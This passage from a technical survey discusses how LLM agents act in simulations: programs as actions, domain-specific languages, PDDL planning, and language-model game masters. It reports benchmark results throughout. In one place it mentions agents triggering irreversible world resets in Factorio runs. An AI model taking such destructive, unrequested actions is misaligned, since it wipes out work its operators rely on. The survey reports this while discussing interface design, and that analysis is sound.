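A program that fails partway has usually changed the environment already. If each of the warehouse program's 50 calls independently succeeds with probability 0.99, all of them succeed with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. About two runs in five stop partway, with some items on shelf 12 and others still in their old places. JSON calls would fail just as often, but the model could respond to each failure before making the next call.

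Such failures were common in the first Factorio experiments. When agents played without a fixed task, 21% to 71% of their programs ended in an error, depending on the model. The published averages imply that the failed programs had typically run 50% to 70% of their lines before the error.

One example on the project's website shows the consequences. An agent was trying to connect its furnaces to a machine that makes gear wheels. Its program emptied and removed two storage chests, then began to lay a belt, but failed because a third chest stood in the way. Running the same program again would probably have failed at its first line, which looks for one of the removed chests. The agent instead wrote a new program that started from the changed factory, removed the third chest and laid the belts.

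The warehouse loop is safe to rerun because it counts the stock afresh and skips anything already on shelf 12. A program with fixed orders, such as "move two lamps from shelf 3", could move four lamps if the agent reruns it after an error. The harness can reduce this risk by reporting which calls took effect, with a message such as "17 items moved. The move of table_fan failed because shelf 5 is locked." If the simulator can save its state, the harness could also undo everything a failed program did. This is simple to reason about, but it discards useful work and, in a world with several agents, may also undo what the others have done.

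#### Acting on outdated information

If the program counted all 25 items first and moved them afterwards, another agent could take some lamps in between, and the move would then fail or leave some behind. The loop above counts each item immediately before moving it, which shortens the delay between counting and moving but doesn't remove it.

A persistent namespace makes the problem worse, because a variable called `drill` looks the same whether the program created it a second or an hour ago, and the machine may since have run out of coal. A designer could store the game time in every returned object so that a program can check how old the information is. The simulator could also reject objects describing machines that no longer exist.

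#### No chance to reconsider

While a program runs, the model can't respond to anything it didn't foresee. Suppose the first `move_item` call returns "Moved 6 desk_lamp. Shelf 12 is close to its weight limit." A model that made this call in JSON would read the warning and might choose another shelf, but the loop ignores the returned text and carries on with the other 24 items.

The model can write its own stopping conditions, such as an assertion that shelf 12 has room, but only for problems it expects. To handle other problems, it can split the work into separate programs wherever it has to make a decision. One program could count the stock and print a short table, and a second could move the goods after the model has read the table. Splitting the work this way takes three replies instead of two and adds two results to the context instead of one.

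How often a program should stop for the model to decide what to do next depends on the environment. An agent moving boxes needs almost no judgement between calls. In a simulated town, an agent has to read what a neighbour says before it can answer, so a program that makes ten remarks in a row would be useless.

Actions that the agent can't undo need more care. In the seven-day Factorio run, one reset of the world reduced completed technologies from five to one, and in 2025 Hopkins and colleagues had already seen agents trigger resets. A designer can leave such operations out of the stubs, or accept them only as separate JSON calls, so that no loop can repeat them. In the warehouse, programs could count and move goods while `ship_order` remained a direct call. This works only if the sandbox blocks every other route from the code to the simulator, which is a security problem with any general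 programming language.

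## Domain-specific languages and the translation of task descriptions

The stubs in the previous section name what the warehouse simulator can do, such as counting and moving goods, but people describe tasks in other terms. Someone who asks an agent to "clear the top shelves before the delivery" mentions no item, quantity or shelf number, so the model has to translate the request before it can write calls. A *domain-specific language* (DSL) shortens this translation. It is a small language or library whose operations name the recurring concepts of one domain, such as "top shelves" or "relocate".

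### From a request to a program

Suppose the twelve shelves form three rows of four, shelves 9 to 12 are the top row, and that row holds seven of the 25 stacks of goods. The translation has five stages, although a model may carry out several at once.

| Stage | A sensible reading | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| identify the concepts | a group of shelves, an instruction to empty them, a deadline | "top" could refer to sales instead of height |
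| bind them to objects | shelves 9 to 12, and the incoming delivery due at 14:00 | only the highest-numbered shelf, or an outgoing delivery |
| choose operations | move the goods | ship them, or throw them away |
| fill in what the speaker left unsaid | the goods go to lower shelves with enough room | they go to a packing area |
| execute and check | the top shelves are empty by 14:00 and all the goods are still in the warehouse | |

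These choices depend on each other. If the delivery is outgoing, the lorry may be coming to collect the goods on the top shelves, and "clear" would then mean `ship_order` instead of `move_item`.

With a suitable DSL, the sensible reading becomes a short program:

```python
delivery = next_delivery("incoming")
top = shelves(level="top")
lower = shelves(level="middle") + shelves(level="bottom")
total = count_units()

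relocate(stock_on(top), to=lower, deadline=delivery.arrival)
assert is_empty(top) and count_units() == total
```

`relocate` finds lower shelves with enough room and calls `move_item` once for each of the seven stacks, so the model doesn't have to write any shelf numbers. The designer of `relocate` has also decided some details the speaker left out, such as whether to split a stack, so the agent handles them the same way every time.

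The check in the last line would catch a program that shipped the goods, but not one that bound "top" to the wrong shelves, because the check uses the same variable as the move.

In TESS, the household agent described earlier, a model first translates the instruction into a check, a set of conditions that the home must satisfy. Each condition is about one object or the relation between two. The agent also uses these conditions to decide which objects to look for, as Xu and colleagues explain. The number of unmet conditions guides the search for a plan, and the search ends when all the conditions hold.

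### A grammar, a library or a planning language

A DSL can have its own grammar, be a library inside a general-purpose language, or be a planning language whose descriptions go to a solver.

In an invented warehouse language with its own grammar, the request might look like this:

```text
SELECT stock WHERE level = "top" INTO to_move
MOVE to_move TO lower_shelves
```

A parser rejects any program outside the language's grammar, and constrained decoding can stop the model from writing one. Programs can only use operations the designer built, so if there is no command for discarding goods, no program can discard them. Every program ends if the language has no loops or recursion.

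The Python program above uses a library instead. The model can combine `relocate(stock_on(top), to=lower)` with ordinary variables, loops and conditions, and has to learn only the new functions. Each function can check its arguments and reject impossible requests. But the library guarantees nothing about the surrounding code, which can do whatever the sandbox allows.

A planning language describes the problem and leaves the solution to software. The most common one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the types of object, the conditions that can hold and the available actions. A task file, also called a problem file, lists the actual objects, the starting state and the goal. This fragment shows an action from the domain file and the goal from the task file:

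```lisp
(:action move_stack
  :parameters (?i - item ?from ?to - shelf)
  :precondition (and (on ?i ?from) (has_room ?to))
  :effect (and (not (on ?i ?from)) (on ?i ?to)))

(:goal (forall (?i - item ?s - top_shelf) (not (on ?i ?s))))
```

The goal is that no item is on any top shelf. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. A planner is *sound* if it returns only valid plans and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists.

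Both guarantees apply to the description, not to the warehouse. In the fragment, moving a stack never uses up the room on a shelf, so a planner could send all seven stacks to shelf 1. The plan would be valid in PDDL but fail in the simulator. Classical planning also assumes that only the agent changes the world, that actions have predictable results and that the agent can observe the whole state (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*). A town with several agents violates the first assumption, and the warehouse violates the last one until the agent has counted all the stock.

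Language models have become good planners themselves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new PDDL tasks against planners that had up to 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best planner solved 234, while GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152.

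A planner still has advantages in a simulation. It runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds, whereas a large model needs far more computing power and a separate check of its plans. The models' lead also depended on the domain. In the planetary rover domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the planners solved between 28 and 34.

### Early systems

In 2022 and 2023, researchers used language models to write both programs and planning files. In Code as Policies, the model wrote Python programs that controlled a robot through functions for perceiving objects and moving. In LLM+P, it translated a task description into a PDDL task file, which a planner then solved. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that LLM+P needed a ready-made domain file and a matching example in the prompt.

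Grammar prompting was designed for domain-specific languages. Each example in the prompt included only the grammar rules needed to write it. For a new request, the model first predicted which rules it would need and then wrote a program that followed them, so it worked with a small part of the language instead of all of it.

Code as Policies depended heavily on its library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, notes that, as the original paper acknowledged, a program can use only what the perception functions can describe and what the control functions can do. Some of these functions also carried out much of a task themselves. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `stack_objs_in_order()`.

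To measure this dependence, they tested 12 models on seven simulated robot tasks with four levels of help. Average success rose with each level, but only one of the three steps between levels replaced low-level functions with higher-level ones. The others added usage examples or perfect information about object positions. The higher-level functions also ruled out some useful programs, such as those that try a second way of finding an object when the first fails. No model's single attempt matched programs written by human experts, which averaged 88.5% success. Models did better when they could revise their low-level programs using descriptions of what had changed in the scene than when they wrote a single high-level program.

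Later agents need fewer ready-made functions. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports 99.0% success on these tasks for Claude Opus 5 with almost none, compared with 68.3% for the agent that Fu and colleagues built from older models. The models differ too much for this comparison to show what the functions contribute, but a strong model can clearly do without most of them on these tasks. Other robot tasks are still difficult. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), nine agents that wrote their own control programs succeeded in 2.7% to 73.3% of attempts at 25 simulated tasks.

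### Unfamiliar languages compared with Python

Models are trained on a great deal of Python and little or no code in most DSLs. *Anka* (Al Mazrouei, 2025) introduces a language for processing tables to test whether good design can make up for this. Each operation has exactly one form, and every intermediate result needs a name, as in `FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders`.

Claude 3.5 Haiku read a syntax guide of about 100 lines and then solved 95.8% of tasks in Anka, compared with 91.2% in Python. The difference came from ten tasks that chain several operations. The model solved all ten in Anka but only six in Python, where a common mistake was reusing a variable name and losing an earlier result. Without these ten tasks, Python would have been slightly ahead. The overall figures also leave out 20 of the 100 tasks, which Al Mazrouei designed to trigger common errors.

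AMPL is an established DSL for optimisation problems, such as deciding how much of each product to make. In *DSL or Code?*, Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues (2026) had four models write 10,560 programs in AMPL or Python for 66 problems. The table shows how often GPT-4o's programs for the 60 public problems ran without an error.

| Procedure | AMPL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| one attempt | 41% | 76% |
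| up to five repairs | 70% | 83% |
| description sorted into parts first, then up to five repairs | 89% | 68% |

In the last procedure, the model first sorted the description into objectives, parameters, variables and constraints. This helped GPT-4o with AMPL and hurt it with Python, so the fairest comparison uses the better procedure for each language, which gives 89% for AMPL and 83% for Python. Among the programs that ran, AMPL's answers were significantly more accurate in five of 32 comparisons, and Python's in none.

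Models do much worse without a guide to the language. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 DSLs without examples in the prompt. On average, 31.4% of programs had valid syntax and only 11.6% did what the task required. Differences between languages accounted for 77% of the variation in correct programs, and differences between models for 8%. The study included no closed frontier models, which would probably have scored higher.

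The share of correct programs was highest for GDScript, a language for writing games, at 47%. It was below 1% for behaviour trees, an XML format that controls robots by arranging actions and conditions in branches. Many of the trees were valid XML but had the wrong branches or order. The automatic check examined their structure without running them, so it may have rejected some trees that would have worked.

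For five of the harder languages, Zhou and colleagues gave the models relevant documentation or examples and let them repair their programs using the checker's feedback. The share of correct programs rose by an average of 16.3 percentage points. Documentation also mattered in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on one benchmark, although GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of the tasks on another, whose problems were more self-contained.

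Strong agents can also avoid writing an unfamiliar language directly by writing a program that generates it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on 80 short problems in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 problems by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, but 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly. With the same restriction, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29.

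For a new simulator, a Python library seems the safer choice because the model already knows the syntax. If the designer needs the guarantees of a separate grammar, the agent can still write Python that generates the DSL program.

### Drawing on a hexagonal board

In *From Abstraction to Action*, Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026) tested whether naming a domain's concepts helps a model understand a request, which none of these comparisons does. They used HEXAGONS, a 2022 collection of 620 drawing tasks. The tasks come from a game in which one player describes a picture on a board of hexagonal tiles and another recreates it. Players earn rewards for both speed and accuracy, so they give short instructions, such as "a blue flower" for seven tiles.

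Each model received all the instructions for a picture and answered in one of three ways:

- **Direct:** a list of tiles, each with its row, column and colour.
- **Python:** a program that computes the same list, with no drawing library.
- **DSL:** a Python program that uses HexaGen, a library of 41 methods for creating, copying, rotating and selecting shapes.

Lisha and Tsarfaty wrote HexaGen by hand after studying the training examples. With it, a program for a row of blue flowers is short:

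```python
centre = Tile(5, 4)
flower = centre + Circle(centre, radius=1)
flower.draw("blue")
flower.grid("right", spacing=1, num_copies=3)
```

The researchers scored each picture by its F1, which combines the share of painted tiles that are right with the share of required tiles that the model painted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct tiles}}{\text{painted tiles} + \text{required tiles}}.$$

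A model that paints eight tiles for a flower and gets six right scores 12/15 = 0.8. The table gives the average F1 over three runs, with the share of perfect pictures in brackets. "Low" and "high" refer to the reasoning setting.

| Model | Direct | Python | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 0.745 (38%) | 0.793 (42%) | 0.853 (51%) |
| GPT-5.1, high | 0.765 (32%) | 0.757 (30%) | 0.831 (44%) |
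| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 0.743 (30%) | 0.807 (38%) | 0.825 (46%) |
| GPT-5.1, low | 0.683 (24%) | 0.708 (23%) | 0.774 (37%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.556 (18%) | 0.587 (17%) | 0.663 (24%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.407 (12%) | 0.495 (15%) | 0.512 (14%) |

Every model had its highest F1 with the DSL, and the top three results slightly exceeded the 2022 human score of 0.821. Gemini 3 Pro still made at least one mistake in about half of the pictures.

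The DSL helped most with the most abstract instructions in HEXAGONS. The three methods did about equally well at the lowest level of abstraction, but the DSL led by up to 0.21 at the two highest levels.

The DSL also helped weaker models more in relative terms. Compared with direct answers, it raised F1 by 13% to 26% for the three weakest models and by 9% to 15% for the three strongest. But the weaker models started from lower scores, and the absolute gains were closer, at 0.09 to 0.11 for the weakest three and 0.07 to 0.11 for the strongest three.

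#### How the models used the DSL

Stronger models used more of the library. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both with high reasoning, used 23 or 24 different methods, compared with 19 or 20 for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. But the lower a model scored, the more calls it made in total, likely because weaker models repeated simple operations where a single call to something like `grid` would have been enough. The comparison covers only five model configurations.

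Showing the model a picture of the board after each instruction did not help. In a separate test that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one instruction at a time, its F1 barely changed when it used the DSL but fell from 0.864 to 0.830 when it answered directly.

#### How much comes from the named concepts

HexaGen also includes the board's correct geometry, including which tiles are neighbours. A model writing plain Python has to program this itself, so some of the gain probably comes from having correct geometry built in rather than from names such as `Circle`.

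Lisha and Tsarfaty also tried a library that can only paint single tiles. GPT-5.1 scored 0.740 with it and 0.831 with the full DSL. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.839 and 0.861, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, although the full DSL raised its share of perfect pictures from 48% to 59%. As with the robot functions, the advantage of a hand-written library may shrink as models improve.

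#### The same idea in computer-aided design

To check the result on another task, Lisha and Tsarfaty used Text2CAD, in which a model turns a description into a three-dimensional object. They added eight functions to CadQuery, a Python library for computer-aided design, and had two models build 885 objects from descriptions at four levels of abstraction. Another model compared pictures of the objects built with and without the new functions.

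The judge chose the DSL version more often in seven of the eight combinations of model and level, and the eighth was almost a tie. Many of the leads were small. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate descriptions, the judge chose the DSL in 17.6% of cases and plain CadQuery in 12.1%, with no winner in the rest.

Part of the benefit came from fewer crashes, because a program that crashed lost the comparison if the other program ran. With the most detailed descriptions, Qwen3's failure rate fell from 51.3% to 35.1% and Gemini's from 21.7% to 13.4%. This reduction was largest for the least abstract descriptions, so Text2CAD is stronger evidence for the general benefit of a DSL than for the pattern found in HEXAGONS.

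### Having a model write the DSL

Writing a library like HexaGen takes expert work, so Lisha and Tsarfaty also had models write one from the training data. The process is called *DSL induction* and had three stages:

1. The model read instructions with their finished pictures and proposed methods for recurring patterns. It read them all at once, in arbitrary batches or in batches of similar instructions.
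2. It wrote the code for each method on top of the minimal library, with examples of correct output. Software removed methods that did not run or failed their own examples.
3. It wrote the documentation that it would later use to solve new tasks.

Each model repeated the process three times for each way of reading the data. The table gives the average F1, and the figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

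| Library | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 30B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 0.740 ± 0.008 | 0.839 ± 0.033 | 0.542 ± 0.003 | 0.371 ± 0.019 |
| induced, all at once | 0.757 ± 0.082 | 0.776 ± 0.069 | 0.565 ± 0.019 | 0.416 ± 0.055 |
| induced, batches | 0.745 ± 0.088 | 0.828 ± 0.032 | 0.480 ± 0.041 | 0.389 ± 0.060 |
| induced, similar batches | 0.704 ± 0.007 | 0.788 ± 0.077 | 0.531 ± 0.025 | 0.441 ± 0.020 |
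| written by hand | 0.831 ± 0.010 | 0.861 ± 0.016 | 0.663 ± 0.019 | 0.512 ± 0.007 |

No method of inducing libraries worked best for every model. Even with the best method for each, the induced libraries produced about a fifth of the hand-written DSL's gain for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3, half for Gemma 3 and none for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Two of GPT-5.1's libraries show why the results varied so much. They covered similar concepts, but one scored 0.816 and the other 0.700. The worse library treated the hexagonal board as a rectangular grid, so seven of its ten methods painted the wrong tiles without raising an error. The test examples, which the model wrote itself, evidently did not expose the mistake. Running the methods on the training tasks and comparing the results with the finished pictures probably would have.

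Other systems, including Voyager, build libraries from programs that already work. DreamCoder, from 2021, looks for fragments that recur in solved programs and turns one into a function if this makes the whole collection shorter. A function that takes 40 symbols to define and saves 12 per use must be used at least four times to do this. LILO added a language model to the search and wrote documentation for the functions. Lisha and Tsarfaty set a harder task in this respect, because their models had only descriptions and pictures to learn from, not working programs.

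Sharma and colleagues provide evidence that code from successful work can transfer. They turned the strong agents' methods for generating Brainfuck into a small Python library that contained no solved problems. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 problems instead of 12, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53 instead of 5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 instead of 4. Written advice about the same methods made little difference. The researchers prepared the library themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can reliably extract one on its own.

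### Requests that a DSL cannot express

Every DSL leaves something out. If the warehouse library has no concept of fragile goods, the agent can't follow "clear the top shelves, but leave anything breakable", whatever program it writes. The danger is that the agent ignores the missing concept and writes a program for the rest of the instruction.

Balyo and colleagues tested whether models notice such gaps. They collected 90 goals from employees of a company that uses planners to test video games. Half of the goals, such as "eliminate bot b1", had a PDDL equivalent in the given domain. "Hide under a staircase" had none because the domain had no staircases. Others involved time limits or were ambiguous, like "build an army of 5 tanks" in a game with several kinds of tank.

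Six models from 2025 each responded correctly to between 92% and 96% of the goals. Half of the goals could not be expressed in PDDL, and the correct response to these was to say so. Each model wrongly produced a PDDL goal in only two to four of these 45 cases. Such mistakes were common with an earlier prompt. The final prompt listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and told the model how to report one.

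A Python library makes this problem less severe because the model can write the missing operation itself if the simulator exposes enough information. For example, it could check each item's description for words such as "glass". In a language with its own grammar, the model can't do this until the designer extends the language.

Extending a DSL means updating its functions, documentation and examples together. If the warehouse adds a fourth row, `shelves(level="top")` has to return different shelves, and saved programs that name the middle and bottom rows will miss the new one. Changing a public language causes a further problem because models have learned the old version. Zhou and colleagues found that models asked to write SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, often wrote fragments in the style of its first version. Upkeep is easier to justify when many tasks share the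 language. Balyo and colleagues note that one description of a game can serve hundreds of tests and needs revision only after a major change.

### Valid programs that misread the request

A program can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, studied this problem in PDDL, where a task file can have a solution even though it states the wrong goal or starting position. They put each file through a series of checks:

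1. A parser confirms that the file is valid PDDL.
2. Another program confirms that it uses only the objects and conditions that the files define.
3. A planner finds a plan, and a validator confirms that the plan works.
4. A language model compares the file with the original description and reports any mismatch.

If a check fails, the model receives the reasons and can revise the file up to twice. Only the last check concerns the meaning of the request, and it depends on a model that can make the same mistake as the one that wrote the file. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini for both roles. Files that passed all four checks still often differed from the reference versions, as they also did in additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these differences may be harmless, because the strictest comparison also rejects a file that states the same task in another way.

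The warehouse program has the same weakness. If the model takes "the delivery" to be tomorrow's instead of today's, every call succeeds and the final assertion holds, but the top shelves may still be full when the lorry arrives. To expose this mistake, the harness can use ordinary code to describe the program's choices before running it: "Move 7 stacks from shelves 9 to 12 to lower shelves before the incoming delivery at 14:00 tomorrow." The person who made the request can then correct the date. A DSL makes this summary easy to generate because `next_delivery` and `relocate` correspond to concepts in the request, whereas a list of seven `move_item` calls contains no reference to the delivery.

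## Free-text actions judged by a simulator

Every interface described so far limits the agent to operations programmed in advance. A *game master* is a model or program that removes this limit. The agent describes in ordinary language what it is trying to do, and the game master decides whether the attempt succeeds and what changes. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which one player narrates the world and rules on what the others attempt.

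Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, work in the simulated warehouse, and Ana writes, "I carry the five desk lamps to shelf 7 and warn Ben that the lorry is early." The first half matches `move_item`, but no tool covers the second half. A designer with a fixed list would have to anticipate warnings, favours, quarrels and everything else colleagues do. With a game master, an agent can attempt anything it can describe, and the reachable states depend on what the game master accepts.

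### One turn in Concordia

Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for social simulations, uses this design. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, build the game master from components that each track one aspect of the world, such as people's locations or money. A component can use ordinary code, calls to a language model, or both. The agents take turns in random order, and Ana's turn would go like this:

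1. The components update, and each sends Ana the part of its state that Ana may know. The location component, for example, gives Ana's own location but not Ben's.
2. Ana's model reads these observations and writes the attempt.
3. The components read the attempt and can update before the game master rules on it.
4. The game master's model reads the attempt and the state of every component. It reasons in several steps and writes an *event statement*: "Ana moved five desk lamps to shelf 7 and told Ben that the lorry was early."
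5. The components read the event statement. The stock component changes its figures, and Ben receives the warning as an observation. An agent who could not have noticed the event receives nothing.
6. The simulation stops if any component ends it. Otherwise the next agent's turn begins.

In mathematical terms, the game master draws the event $e_t$ from a probability distribution:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(z_t), a_t).$$

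Here $a_t$ is the attempt, $z_t$ is the states of the components, and $f^e$ turns those states into text for the model. The same attempt in the same state can therefore have different results.

According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, the game master's most important job is to maintain the *grounded variables*, the quantities that matter to the experiment, such as money or votes. Python code tracks them, and the game master rejects attempts that would violate them, such as an agent spending more money than it has. But the code depends on the wording of the event statement. If the statement reads "Ana moved some lamps", the stock component can't determine how many to subtract.

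Designers can also restrict the free text. Concordia can ask an agent for a number or a choice from a list, which is useful for votes. When an agent uses its phone, the game master can start a smaller simulation in which the apps are Python classes with typed methods. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) divides psychology experiments into scenes, each with a set location, characters and events, so that the agents follow the experimental procedure.

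### Closed action sets in social simulation

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a social media simulator, takes the opposite approach. Each simulated user chooses from 21 actions, including posting, following, reposting, disliking and doing nothing. Code carries out each action by updating a database, which also stores every user's full history. The system can simulate a million users.

| | Game master | Closed list of actions |
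|---|---|---|
| what researchers can count | coded variables, and other events once someone has classified the text | every post, follow and repost |
| what they can reproduce | the starting conditions, but not necessarily the result of an attempt | the effect of each action, though agents may choose differently |
| what they can attribute to the agents | the attempt, while the outcome also reflects the game master's judgment | the choice of action, given the posts that the agent saw |

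Yang and colleagues used these counts to compare the simulation with 198 real cases of posts spreading on X. The number of users and the maximum breadth of the spread roughly matched the real figures, but the simulated chains of reposts were too short. The average error across these measures was about 30%. But posts and comments are still free text, so the researchers needed another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether opinions had become more extreme.

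A closed list of actions also limits what researchers can discover. Users in OASIS can't send private messages, so researchers could learn nothing about the agents from a lack of secret coordination.

Even when agents choose from a closed list of actions, other parts of the simulation affect the results. A recommendation system chooses which posts agents see, and a schedule of probabilities determines when they are active. When Yang and colleagues removed the recommendation system, posts spread much less. *EcoLANG* (2025) switches it off in OASIS to reduce randomness. Agents also read in its description of the `do_nothing` action that most of the time they don't feel like reposting or liking a post, so a low number of reposts may be due to this sentence and not to their opinion of the posts.

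### Tools played by a language model

A third design keeps typed tool calls but has no program behind them. A language model reads each call and invents the reply. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, use this method to test agents on work for which no public test environment exists, such as emergency triage or monitoring a nuclear reactor. The designer writes a configuration with four parts instead of a simulator:

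| Part | What it would contain for the warehouse |
|---|---|
| system prompt | the rules, such as "a move fails if the first shelf holds too few units", and the format of replies |
| tool schema | `count_stock`, `move_item` and `ship_order`, with typed arguments and sample replies |
| initial state | a JSON object that puts six desk lamps on shelf 3 |
| state description | a note for each field, such as "falls when units leave the shelf" |

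The simulating model has no separate record of the state after the first call, so it has to work out the current stock from the initial state and the conversation so far.

OccuBench has 382 tasks in 100 professional scenarios, with an average of 5.5 tools and 16.2 calls per task. Hu and colleagues generated the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, ran each one several times, and discarded those that agents solved every time or never. A model then judged each test run against a list of criteria. Among 15 agents, completion rates ranged from 53.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.6% for GPT-5.2.

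Simulated tools make it easy to test how agents handle faults, because the designer only has to add a rule to the system prompt. Nine agents completed an average of 67.5% of tasks when there were no faults and 62.6% when some calls returned obvious errors, such as timeouts. The average fell to 53.4% when some calls silently left out data or returned old values. The agents could have recovered by repeating the call, but the replies showed no sign of a problem.

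#### How scores depend on the simulating model

Hu and colleagues then ran eight agents on the same tasks with three different simulating models. The table gives completion rates.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
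| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent, but agents scored by far the lowest when it was the simulator. The rankings were more stable than the scores. Of the 28 pairs of agents, 24 kept their order when Qwen replaced Gemini as the simulator, and 21 did when GPT-5.2 replaced it. A completion rate from such a benchmark therefore means little without the name of the simulating model, though a large gap between two agents probably reflects a real difference.

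Hu and colleagues blame the low scores on mistakes by GPT-5.2 and give three examples, but only the first is clear-cut. The agent had to discharge a hospital patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent used one of them.

In the second example, GPT-5.2 correctly left a database specialist off a staff list, though the omission was presented as an error. In that run, the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and the specialist was tier 2.

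In the third, GPT-5.2 refused a return because the 30-day return period had expired. Hu and colleagues call this an invented rule, but the order record did include a 30-day period, and the configuration evidently didn't specify whether to enforce it. Some of the difference between simulators may therefore arise because Gemini happened to fill gaps in the configurations the way the task writers expected. Task selection also favoured Gemini, since Hu and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could solve with Gemini as the simulator.

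### Right replies and wrong states

A simulating model can also give a correct reply while getting the changes to the environment's state wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 tool calls from 167 environments with working code. Seven models received the current state, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

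The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time on average when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy fell further as the number of changes grew. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states after three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. In the warehouse, the agent would read "Moved 5 desk_lamp" while the stock figures stayed the same, and it would have no reason to suspect a problem until the result of a later call contradicted the reply.

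These figures probably overstate the problem, because a single wrong field counted as failure and some fields, such as the time of a transaction, were impossible to predict without running the code. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off.

A simulator's errors accumulate over a long run. In an early test, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the steps that changed the state of a text game. At that rate, the chance of getting ten such steps right in a row is $0.599^{10}$, or about 0.6%. GPT-4 also predicted the direct effects of actions better than changes that happen on their own, such as a cup filling under a running tap.

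### Lenient judgments

Game masters may also let an agent succeed because of how it words its attempt. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a horror role-playing game whose rules require a dice roll for risky actions. The models had to decide whether an action needed a roll or succeeded automatically. The researchers worded each action in four ways, and the table shows how often GPT-5.4 skipped a required roll.

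| Wording | Example | Rolls skipped |
|---|---|---|
| plain | "I try to climb the wall" | 8.3% |
| claimed expertise | "As an expert, I easily scale the surface" | 19.0% |
| irrelevant reasoning | "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty" | 43.1% |
| assumed success | "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed" | 14.3% |

GPT-5.4 never asked for an unnecessary roll, so all its mistakes about rolls favoured the player. It was among the more lenient models, skipping more than the average 9.3% of required rolls. Newer models were not always stricter. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes than GPT-5, although GPT-5.5 made fewer than either.

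Three quarters of the statements used persuasive wording, so the average is probably higher than in ordinary play. But an agent may not mean to deceive when it writes "I carry the lamps over without dropping any". If the game master accepts such claims, an experiment may reward confident writing instead of good plans.

### Outcomes that vary between runs

Game masters may also rule differently when an experimenter repeats a run, and one different ruling can change the rest of the run. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that Concordia simulations may drift from their intended topic. They also note that letting agents act at the same time makes a simulation much faster but often leads to inconsistencies, such as Ana and Ben both taking the last lamp.

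An experimenter should therefore repeat each condition many times and report the spread of results. Saving every ruling also lets the experimenter replay a run exactly and check whether a surprising result began with an agent's choice or the game master's.

### Dividing the work between code and a model

The most direct remedy is to keep quantities and fixed rules in code and use a model only for the rest. In the warehouse, code would count the lamps, and a model would determine how Ben reacts to the warning. Ongoing processes, such as the lorry's approach, also belong in code because GPT-4 has difficulty with them.

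In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built a game master for a simplified *Dungeons & Dragons*. Code handles the map, the dice and the characters' health. One model judges whether an action fits the rules and the story, and another narrates the result. Each map square stores a record of what happened there, and the narrating model receives that record when a player comes near, so that a player can't break the same object twice.

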